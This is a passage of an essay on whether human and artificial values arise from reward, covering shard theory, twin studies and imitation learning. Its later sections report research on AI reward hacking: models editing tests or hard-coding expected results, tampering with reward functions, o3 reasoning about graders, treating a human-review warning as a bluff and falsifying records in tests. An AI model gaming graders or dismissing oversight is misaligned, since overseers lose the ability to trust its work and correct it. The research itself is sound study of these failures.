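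The premise that all human values are learned from innate reward is too strong, because some wants need little or no learning. A newborn's dislike of pain, for example, isn't a leftover of anything. Rigoli thinks the same is true of some motives less tied to the body. In every culture researchers have studied, very young children help adults without prompting and seek closeness and shared attention. They also explore new and surprising things even when it brings them no other benefit. The premise is more plausible if it covers only acquired values, such as love for a particular person, honesty or loyalty to a country.

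### Learning from scratch

One argument for premise 1 starts from how little of the brain's content seems to be innate:

1. Most of the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of the brain's complex thinking, starts out without innate content and learns from experience.
2. People need the cortex to think about such things as honesty and death.
3. So nobody is born valuing honesty or fearing death.
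4. Only reinforcement from innate reward can give value to something a person has learned to think about.

Therefore people learn to value honesty and fear death by reinforcement from innate reward.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains how Byrnes arrives at something like the first step. He groups the cortex with the hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum as the part of the brain that can do little at birth and learns throughout life. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly follow rules that evolution fixed, and produce the signals that train the rest. Pope and Turner likewise assume that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random.

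This is compatible with a lot of innate structure. Byrnes thinks that genes determine most or all of the cortex's large-scale wiring, which biases each region to learn certain kinds of pattern, and that only the fine connections start out random. He compares the cortex to an image-recognition program. Engineers decide in advance which layers connect to which, but the program can't recognize a cat until training has adjusted the strengths of the connections.

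The essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. But counting cell types is indirect evidence, since a few types could form innate circuits in the cortex. According to the essay itself, Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details.

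Byrnes also points out that people have roughly 25,000 genes but 100 trillion connections between brain cells. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and he obviously doesn't have a separate gene for each. Genes therefore can't list every liking one by one, but they might still produce a general one, such as a love of kin, because a short recipe can generate a large structure. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby add that genes needn't specify what a child's surroundings will reliably supply. Every child sees objects fall, so much of her understanding of gravity can come from experience.

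Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because innate wants can appear after birth. Sexual desire, for example, develops at puberty, and Byrnes himself thinks innate reward changes as people mature.

### Genes and learned concepts

Pope and Turner have a second argument, which concerns how genes could attach value to a concept at all:

1. The brain cells that represent a learned concept such as death differ from person to person.
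2. Genes can connect an innate circuit only to cells whose role is predictable before learning.
3. So genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.
4. The only other way for a learned concept to gain value is by reinforcement from rewards with simple triggers, such as sweetness.

Therefore people learn to fear death, or to value honesty, by reinforcement from such rewards.

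Byrnes finds the first step easy to accept. Most people may store the concept of death in roughly the same area, but it would be strange if they all used the same cells. Small children don't have the concept yet, and some cultures might have two concepts where others have one.

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects the argument. He points out that genes build hearts and spines without access to a finished one, and says that by Pope and Turner's reasoning no complex organ could have evolved. Pope replied that the argument only limits which mechanisms are available, much as chemistry limits how a cell can work. The reply seems right about step 2. A heart grows in a predictable place, so genes can arrange for nerves to reach it, but nobody could predict before a child's birth which of her brain cells will come to represent honesty.

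Miller's objection weakens step 4 more, since evolution may have found an indirect route. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors would let innate circuits respond to thoughts that no gene could have wired them to detect. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. No innate circuit represents "admired colleague", but a predictor has learned which thoughts tend to come before an innate reaction like shame, so the thought of the colleague can trigger shame. Byrnes thinks laughter develops similarly. A baby laughs when she detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo, and as she grows up, increasingly abstract situations come to fit that description.

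Young songbirds show that rewards can have complicated triggers. A bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird inherits the tendency to compare its notes with a standard, but it learns the standard from its tutor. If this counts as innate reward, innate reward can depend on something an animal has learned, and step 4 wrongly limits it to simple triggers.

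That makes premise 1 easier to defend but less surprising. It is much bolder to claim that the girl's love grew out of sugar and warmth than to claim that she has innate circuits for affection and shame, and that experience determined which people activate them.

### What twins can show

Miller's main objection comes from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations:

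heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' scores on an honesty questionnaire correlate at 0.5, and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. Heritability is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The effect of growing up in the same home is the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, and usually a negligible effect of the shared home. Miller reports heritabilities of about 0.4 for political values, and cites other studies that found genetic influence on religiosity, vegetarianism, concern for justice and attitudes to dishonesty. He argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience determined everything else, heritability should fall as children grow up. Heritability instead rises for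 many traits. The best-known example is intelligence, whose heritability one review put at about 0.2 in infancy and 0.8 in adulthood. In another study, the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope said he had roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He thinks shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism, because it concerns how genes affect values rather than how much. Byrnes suggested that genetic differences make people's reward circuitry differ. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but she never hears an authoritarian argument during her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people, reads more books, and finds the ideas that suit her. Her genes then affect her politics more at forty than at ten,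 although she learned all her opinions. Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward would make authoritarian politics appealing.

Genes could also affect values by changing how people learn. Turner made this point about mathematical skill, which is heritable even though there was little evolutionary pressure for it. Genetic differences might affect how brain cells first connect, or how readily they change, in regions that people later use for mathematics.

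Heritability can't show whether a value is innate or learned. It can be near zero for a trait that genes produce, such as having two legs, because most people with fewer than two lost a leg to injury or illness. It can also be high for something people learn, if genes affect what they find rewarding. Miller's evidence refutes the idea that everyone starts with the same rewards and differs only in upbringing, but premise 1 doesn't depend on that idea.

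The small effect of the shared home is harder for the argument to explain. If parents' praise and biscuits largely determined what children value, two unrelated children adopted into the same family should end up with noticeably similar values. A defender can reply that the same praise rewards one child more than another, or that friends' approval matters more than parents'. Twin studies also cover only the homes in the population they sample, which may include few very harsh ones. Still, anyone who attributes a woman's honesty to her parents' praise has to explain why a brother raised by the same parents can care much less about honesty.

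### Adopting other people's ends

People may also acquire values by watching what others pursue, without getting any reward themselves. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched an adult attack a doll, and nobody rewarded or punished the adult. These children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not seen an attack. Rigoli suggests they inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll, then adopted that goal themselves.

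He considers two other explanations, that the children copied the movements automatically or that they copied the adult to bond with him. Automatic copying can't explain why people who imitate often find their own way to the same result. Bonding doesn't obviously explain why the children attacked the doll when the adult wasn't there.

Most other experiments leave the matter open. In a 2004 study, reading about someone who was trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. In another, participants chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones on a stranger's behalf, and their own choices then moved towards the stranger's. But they received feedback on each choice, and the stranger's approval may have rewarded them. Participants in a third study came to favour a symbol after seeing someone else choose it, but the symbols led to money,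 so they may have thought the other person knew which one paid.

Rigoli regards a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek as among the best evidence. Children aged three to five did a task and received a plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs made no difference to their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children had done to earn them. When they next worked for discs, their performance improved. The discs had never brought them food, praise or anything else they wanted, so Rigoli concludes that they now wanted discs as an end.

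The study shows that an object can become rewarding to a child who has never received anything good along with it, but it doesn't show that the child's own innate rewards played no part. The children may have supposed that the discs were good for something, since other children were collecting them. Nobody told them that the discs were useless and then checked whether they still wanted them. They may also have wanted to have what the others had, which could be an innate social motive.

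There are evolutionary arguments on both sides. Rigoli suggests that people who adopt one another's ends cooperate more easily. Miller suspects that evolution made much of the brain's reward circuitry resistant to outside influence, because other people would exploit any way to change what someone wants.

### When the caregiver leaves

If a mother's praise teaches her son to tidy his room, reinforcement learning predicts that he will stop once she is no longer there to praise him, but many children continue. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that a child learns to predict what his caregiver would reward and then rewards himself accordingly.

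They tested the idea in a computer simulation. A program moved around a grid of 25 squares that contained three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave the program a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. Ignoring discounting, a four-step trip to the square therefore earned a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 while the caregiver was present. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the same trip earned −0.18. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the square.

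A second learner also had a neural network that learned, while the caregiver was present, to predict the reward for each action. When she left, the network's predictions replaced her rewards. The learner's total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. The learner whose caregiver left kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver stayed.

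The learner could also keep learning in new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with one obstacle, removed the caregiver and let it practise with five obstacles. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning, and not detectably worse than a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver was gone.

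The method failed when the network had only a twelfth of the data to learn from. The learner moved in loops that earned it predicted reward, and it reached the square less often. A child who had seen too little of what his mother praised might similarly line up his shoes every evening but leave the rest of the room a mess.

The simulation shows how a socially learned value could persist, but it doesn't count against premise 1. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner already finds the caregiver's rewards rewarding, which could represent an innate liking for approval. The value also persists partly because the network learns only from the caregiver, so nothing that happens after she leaves can correct it. But the reward that sustains the value after she leaves is itself learned. If people work this way, a value can originate in innate reward and later depend on learned reward.

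### Language and approval

A critic of shard theory argues that values come more from a long social process than from each person's rewards. Large groups need norms to hold together, and over generations these norms become ideas such as honour, fairness and rights. Children learn these ideas mainly through language, by picking up which words go together. A boy who reads adventure stories learns that betrayal goes with shame and courage with praise before he is ever in a position to betray anyone. He can learn this without any reward, by predicting what comes next in the story.

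A person can learn what others value without coming to value it, as when an anthropologist learns everything a tribe believes about honour but doesn't care about honour herself. The critic agrees that innate drives have to ground what language teaches. The question is then which drives could turn the belief that people admire courage into a desire to be brave.

Byrnes thinks one innate reward is approval reward. He says an innate circuit produces a positive signal when a friend or someone we admire seems to feel good about us, and a negative signal when that person seems to feel bad about us. This would make us seek credit, avoid blame and follow our friends' norms. It would also explain why we copy others selectively. Thirteen-year-olds imitate seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, which would be odd if people simply adopted whatever goals they observed.

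Approval reward could also work when nobody is watching. Byrnes proposes that imagining a friend's approval produces a weaker version of the signal, and that people may do this as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is what pride is, and that it shapes which desires people regard as their own. A woman who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will tend to say that she "really" wants to do whichever one her friends admire and has a weakness for the other.

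If Byrnes is right, the children who attacked the doll while the adult was away could still have been getting approval reward by imagining the adult. The disc study has a similar explanation if the children wanted to be like the others. Both would then be cases of learning from innate reward.

Approval can't be the whole explanation, because people have to care about something before they can approve of it. One of Byrnes's readers asked how people could have started punishing harmless breaches of custom to win approval, before anyone saw punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes answered that it could start with ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister wants sushi, and Alice gets angry because her evening is at stake. Everyone learns that people get angry about what they care about, so they can show a friend that they care about honesty by getting angry at a liar.

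The account is speculative, since Byrnes has guessed where the circuit is but nobody has found it. The account may also explain too much. Byrnes thinks people who rebel against their friends' norms almost always get their own norms from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters, historical figures, or the idea that being unique is admirable. If imagined approval counts, it is hard to describe a value that approval reward couldn't have produced.

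### Goals that produce reward

Premise 1 assumes that reward comes first and produces values. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that values often come first and produce reward. They start from what they call the reward paradox. Nature doesn't award points the way a video game does. An animal eating an apple gets only a taste, and its brain has to work out what the taste is worth.

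They propose that reward measures progress towards a set of desired states. Let δ (delta) be the distance between a person's present state and the state she aims for. The reward for an action is then

R = δ before the action − δ after it

Suppose a woman is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. If we plot the two shortages at right angles, her distance from the desired state is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²), about 4.24, so the reward is about 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), about 4.47, so the reward is only about 0.53, because she needs food less than water.

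Juechems and Summerfield extend this to goals that aren't bodily. A student who has decided to become a lawyer finds passing her exams rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. They cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. In their own experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance. Because the game paid people for balance, this is only modest support for the idea that people seek balance among their goals in life.

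If the student's reward depends on her goal, she can't have acquired the goal from that same reward. Juechems and Summerfield notice this circularity. They suggest that simple needs might give rise to more complex goals step by step, or that people take goals from friends and advertising, but they concede that "we do not know how goals are computed." They also accept that people do some things simply for pleasure, such as taking another bite of dessert when full. Some earlier, innate reward may have led the student to want to be a lawyer, as a defender of premise 1 can say, but Juechems and Summerfield's theory gives no reason to believe it.

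### Dividing up the possibilities

Aronowitz suggests that values may also come from how people frame their choices. To plan, a person has to divide endless possibilities into a few options, which reinforcement learning researchers call a state space. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a committed atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat with dairy. Yet when she plans her lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" where someone else might ask "spicy or mild?", so she ends up eating different things than they would.

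The way an agent divides up its options can reveal its purpose. For example, one robot in a hedge maze might be built to trim the hedges, another to find the way out and a third to clear obstacles. The trimmer has to distinguish tall hedges from short ones, while the robot finding the way out needs only a floor plan. An engineer who saw only these divisions could often guess each robot's job. Aronowitz accepts that if an engineer derived a robot's divisions from its rewards, they merely reflect what the robot values.

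Aronowitz argues that in people, the divisions have other sources. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is when French tends to use a new verb. People's divisions can also survive a change in their values, as Masha's did. Aronowitz concludes that such divisions are part of what a person values, and that Masha is therefore ambivalent about her old way of life. Masha could resolve this by changing how she plans or by coming to care about the old rules again.

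Aronowitz's examples show that present rewards don't fully explain how people make decisions, but none of them clearly shows a value that reward had no part in forming. French speakers who press a key when someone turns a corner don't necessarily care about corners. Masha's question about lunch may be only a habit, which we could test by seeing whether she minds when a friend serves her both. If she does mind, her parents' approval may have taught her to, in which case the value came from reward.

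Another of Aronowitz's examples comes closer. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with his brother, who does, and he picks up his brother's habit of sorting windows into those that birds can see and those they fly into. Aronowitz thinks Zaid now has a reason to start caring about birds, because caring about them would make his outlook more coherent. If he came to care for that reason, he would have acquired a value partly by reflection.

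Moral argument raises the same issue. Suppose a man who would ruin his shoes to save a drowning child reads an argument that distance can't make a child's life matter less, and starts sending money abroad. A defender of the reward account can say that he already cared about children and has only noticed more of them he could help. But suppose he also comes to accept that fairness matters even when it helps nobody. He didn't care about that before, and it isn't obvious what reinforced it. Pope and Turner admit that their account doesn't cover moral reflection or cultural learning. Shard theorists have described moral reflection as deliberation among shards, but this doesn't yet explain how deliberation could produce a value that none of the shards had.

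### A version that could be false

A defender can meet each of these challenges by adding to the list of innate rewards. They can say that imitation brings approval, that curiosity brings novelty, and that the man who accepted the argument about fairness enjoyed being consistent. But if "reward" means whatever strengthens a value, premise 1 is true by definition and therefore trivial. Garson's reinforcement hedonism faced the same objection about the word "pleasure".

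| What counts as innate reward | Status of premise 1 for acquired values |
|---|---|
| Food, drink, warmth, sex and relief from pain | Probably false, since children also seem to learn from company and novelty |
| These plus a stated list of social and exploratory rewards, such as company, approval and novelty | Plausible but unproven |
| Anything that strengthens a value | True by definition |

Only the middle version is worth arguing about, and it must specify in advance what triggers each reward. This is difficult for novelty. Rigoli lists curiosity among the innate motives but then doubts whether it belongs there, because no gene makes a particular toy valuable and the toy loses its appeal once the child is used to it. The songbird's reward raises the same doubt, since it depends on a song the bird had to learn. It is reasonable to call a reward innate if genes determine the circuit and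 the kind of thing it responds to, even if the particular example comes from experience. Under this rule, the reward from the learned network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation would not be innate, though the liking for approval that trained it could be.

To refute this version, researchers would have to find a person or animal that acquired a new end while every reward on the list was absent. Rigoli sketches an experiment they could build on, in which an animal watches another press a lever that turns on a light, and later gets a chain that turns on the same light. The light must never have come before food or anything else that either animal wants. Researchers could add a drug that blocks the watching animal's reward signals while it watches and wears off before the test. If the animal, when alone, then worked for the light more than animals that had only seen the light come on, it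 would have acquired an end without reinforcement. A failure would be less informative, because the drug might also have stopped the animal from paying attention.

Nobody could do this with honesty, but people differ in ways that might help. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths get little or no approval reward. If he is right, and if copied values depend on approval, sociopaths should rarely adopt other people's ideals as ends, though they may learn to imitate them when that benefits them. If many sociopaths sincerely held such ideals, and acted on them in secret even to their own disadvantage, approval reward could not be what makes people adopt others' values as their own.

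## Whether values learned by artificial agents fit the same description

Researchers can train a computer program repeatedly with different rewards, save copies during training and test each copy separately. Because they cannot do this with a person, it is easier to find out whether a program's learned values are reward-directed, reward-formed, reward-sustained or reward-outlasting.

### How reward changes a network

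Most of these programs are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In policy-gradient training, when a network's action is followed by a reward, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar situations.

Imagine a robot with only three weights, one for each of three features: seeing a can on the floor, seeing a blue wall and predicting that an action will bring reward. Let x be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The robot adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a total, z, and drops whatever is in front of it into a bin with probability

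p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If it does this and receives a reward R, each weight w changes by the rule

w becomes w + αR(1 − p)x

where α is again the learning rate. Suppose every weight starts at 0, α and R are both 1, and the robot meets a can in a blue room. Then z is 0 and p is 0.5. The robot happens to bin the can, and its trainer presses a reward button. The weights for the can and the wall each rise by 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The weight for predicting reward stays at 0, because the robot made no such prediction. The next time it sees a can in a blue room, z is 1 and p is 0.73.

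Reward has strengthened the robot's response to cans without giving it any interest in reward, much as shard theory describes for a baby and juice. Reward has also strengthened its response to the wall, which happened to be there. The robot is now as likely to reach out in a blue room with no can as in a red room with one, since p is 0.62 in both. Training can separate the can from the wall colour only by presenting one without the other.

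Real networks have no labelled features like these, and training also changes how they represent their inputs. But their updates likewise depend on what was active inside the network when it acted.

### Turner's claim about reward optimizers

Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will not usually produce what he called a reward optimizer. He defined this as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. A woman would qualify if she reliably chose the reward signal that comes with pizza, without the pizza, over pizza without the signal.

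Turner's example is a robot that has spent a long time putting rubbish in a bin and then learns that pressing a button produces its reward. The robot could press the button, but its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. It may also predict that pressing the button once would make it press the button more in future, so that even less rubbish would reach the bin. By the standards it has learned, pressing the button is a bad plan. Turner accepts that a robot that bumped into the button early in training might become addicted to pressing it, and he advises keeping the robot away from the button until it can foresee the effects.

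One objection is that training selects whichever networks get the most reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red things as much as getting reward. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet few people aim at it. This reply defeats the argument from selection alone, but it doesn't show which of the things that accompany reward a network will pursue.

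Turner's definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without any idea of reward. If the robot got hooked on the button by accident, it would be a reward optimizer under this definition, but its button-pressing would be only reward-formed. The button-pressing would be reward-directed only if the robot did it because it predicted reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note that his argument concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a network to act without a built-in procedure for planning ahead. Critics have objected that the most capable systems do plan, and that a network trained this way can learn to plan.

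### Programs that plan for reward

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go, searches through possible continuations before it moves. It favours moves for which the estimated value plus a bonus for exploring is high, and it plays some simulated games to the end, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. We can reasonably call this a search for reward. But in Go, winning and getting reward coincide, so we can't tell from the search which AlphaGo would prefer if it could have only one.

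A planner might also turn down a chance to tamper with its reward. The woman who rated the wire at 1 and juice at 6 was planning, but she chose using the scores her plans received at the time. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, would take control of its own reward, but he doubts that real systems will resemble it.

The other criticism uses an example with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left. If engineers stop the training and then move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. Suppose they use the same method to train a network that has a memory and sees the reward from each choice, and they often move the reward between levers during training. If they later fix its weights and move the reward again, the network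 fails a few times and then switches to the rewarded lever.

A trained network's behaviour can match a calculation that the training method never performs. Suppose the left lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has just swapped them. A failure on the left is four times as likely if they have been swapped, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024. This raises the odds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, slightly better than even, and it becomes worth changing levers. Training across many swaps rewards networks for behaving as though they had done this calculation.

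So a network can plan even if its training method doesn't. The network with a memory also comes closer to being reward-directed than the simple one, since its choices depend on information about which actions bring reward. But here too, getting reward is the whole task, so the example can't show that the network would give up a task for reward.

### A coin, a wall and too many keys

To learn what a network pursues, researchers have to separate reward from the things that usually come with it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and crosses obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed coins at random, the network still avoided the obstacles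 skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The network still picked up many coins, because any agent that runs right will hit some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that moved rightward at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it learned to avoid monsters and lava.

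Adding a little variety to the training largely fixed the problem. In Langosco's experiments, the network pursued the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a network that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then found coins wherever they were. As with the can and the blue wall, training could favour either the coin or the end of the level only once the coin appeared away from the end.

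Reward trained the network to run right, but nothing suggests that the network ran right in order to get reward. Running right wasn't clearly a means to the coin either, because the fact that it led to the coin during training doesn't show that the network did it in order to get the coin.

CoinRun also shows that state value can be a poor guide to what an agent pursues. The network had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated state value to help train the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the agent did not want to be at the wall, even though the critic gave its highest estimate just before it.

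Another of Langosco's games comes closer to a means that has turned into an end. A player collects keys, uses each one to open a chest and gets reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the network still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it already had.

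Langosco and his colleagues call the keys an instrumental goal, and in the game they are a means to opening chests. But the network's interest in keys is a strict leftover only if it once sought keys in order to open chests. It may instead have been drawn to keys from the beginning, simply because picking them up came before reward. Researchers could check by saving copies of the network throughout training and testing each one in a level with keys but no chests. If early copies ignored the keys and later ones collected them, that would be good evidence of a strict leftover.

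Langosco and his colleagues suggest judging whether a game-playing network has a goal by asking whether its behaviour is easier to predict by supposing that it pursues one or that it follows a fixed routine. They tried this on a small grid. They put the probability of goal pursuit at 0.9999 for a program that kept walking to the place where its goal had been in training, and at 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. Pursuing a goal in this sense is much less than people mean by caring about something, but it is about as much as a rat shows by pressing a lever for a light.

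### When learning stops

Without further training, the CoinRun network would run past coins forever. That tells us little about how firmly it values reaching the end of the level, because engineers usually fix a network's weights when training ends, and no correction takes place after that. By contrast, a human value that survives years of disappointment has resisted correction.

To find out whether a network's value is reward-sustained, researchers have to resume training without the old reward. In the lever example, the simple network would then slowly unlearn its choice of left. A network with fixed weights may also adapt, as the one with a memory did when the levers moved. Lasting behaviour in such a network is slightly better evidence of a lasting value, because the network could have responded to the change.

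Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also differ from brains in that they first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text and only later get reward for their answers. Learning from text can make a model tend to reply as a helpful, honest person would before it has received any reward. If that tendency counts as a value, it isn't reward-formed. The claim that all values come from reward is therefore harder to defend for language models than for people, who have innate rewards.

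Models also learn about reward from the same text, as Turner later acknowledged. In 2022 he had assumed that a network, like a child, would learn its main values before it could think about reward. But a language model has read about reward, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. In the robot's rule, x for a thought about reward can be 1 from the start of that training, so reward can strengthen that thought too.

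Training on many kinds of task may even strengthen reasoning about the grader the most. Suppose a model solves one task of each of ten kinds, and each time reasons about what the grader will check. A method that suits only one kind of task gets credit once, while reasoning about the grader gets credit ten times. This is some reason to expect models to think about graders more as training broadens, but it doesn't show that they will. Such reasoning has to help in each task, and models might do just as well by concentrating on the work.

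Designers can also change an artificial agent's reward at any time, whereas a parent can praise different behaviour but cannot replace a child's liking for sweetness. A company can reward a model for solving programming problems one month and for honesty the next, so a habit that looks permanent may last only until the next round of training.

### Reward hacking and Turner's reply

Companies often train language models on programming tasks using an automatic grader that scores each answer, for example by running tests on the code. Models sometimes get a high score in ways nobody intended, such as writing the expected test results into the program or editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

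In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper linking reward hacking to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of misbehaviour begins to misbehave in other ways. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite that paper as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour in situations unlike those in training. They think the models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

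When people ask Turner whether reward hacking shows that models pursue reward after all, he replies that the term covers two different things. A model that writes test results into its program has found an unintended way to do well. A model that rewrites its reward function to return the highest possible number is trying to increase the signal itself. Turner thinks almost all the hacking so far is of the first kind, and his claim concerned only the second. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards altering its own reward function. In about 33,000 trials, it almost never did so.

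He adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. If a model writes that a step will earn a higher reward, it may mean only that the step is good, or it may be repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may also want reward for the sake of something else.

Turner's distinction is a good one, and much reward hacking may be only reward-formed. If editing a test happened to bring reward early on, training could strengthen the habit of editing tests without the model reasoning about the grader. One sign of such a habit is that it continues when it no longer makes sense. For example, some users complain that a model keeps using stock phrases even after acknowledging that the users dislike them. If the model had been using the phrases to please them, it should have stopped.

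But a model might also edit a test because it has worked out what the grader will check. The hacking looks the same in both cases, so it supports neither Turner nor his critics. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to find out whether the behaviour depends on what the model expects the grader to reward.

### Thinking about the grader

Models reason about graders, and some do so more as training goes on. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied versions of o3, a language model released in 2025, from a period of training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. They looked for reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that wasn't part of the situation described to the model. Such reasoning became more common in tests of both ability and good behaviour. In one test, it increased while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same,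 so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

This reasoning didn't reliably lead to bad behaviour, and successful reward hacking during this part of training remained very rare. Later training, including safety training, reduced the reasoning far more in one test than in another. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of attempts with such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, the share with such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders in the first test or just stopped writing those thoughts down.

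*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple conflict between what a user asks for and what a grader rewards. For example, the instructions ask for an even number, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggests that an odd one will get the reward. The late copy of o3 tended to follow the hint when it was labelled "reward", and training also made it more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". It didn't do this with hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't following every conspicuous hint.

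The late copy sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. It also did so when warned that a person would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded that the warning was a bluff. The released version of o3 followed the hints less often. The late copy's choices fit reward-directed behaviour, but because the hint was in the prompt, the copy might have treated the exercise as a puzzle and the hint as the real instruction.

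### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and his colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that described what graders and other people prefer. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy its behaviour from them.

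At first they changed only one party's preference at a time. This didn't work, because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might suppose that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. They therefore set two parties against each other. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. The measure is

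gap = rate of double marks when the grader prefers them − rate of double marks when the leaders prefer them

If the rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leaders would have a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method correctly identified the grader and leader versions in all four programming tests. It worked less well for the user version, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the user version had learned its new aim least thoroughly.

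They then tested four copies of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to whoever the documents described.

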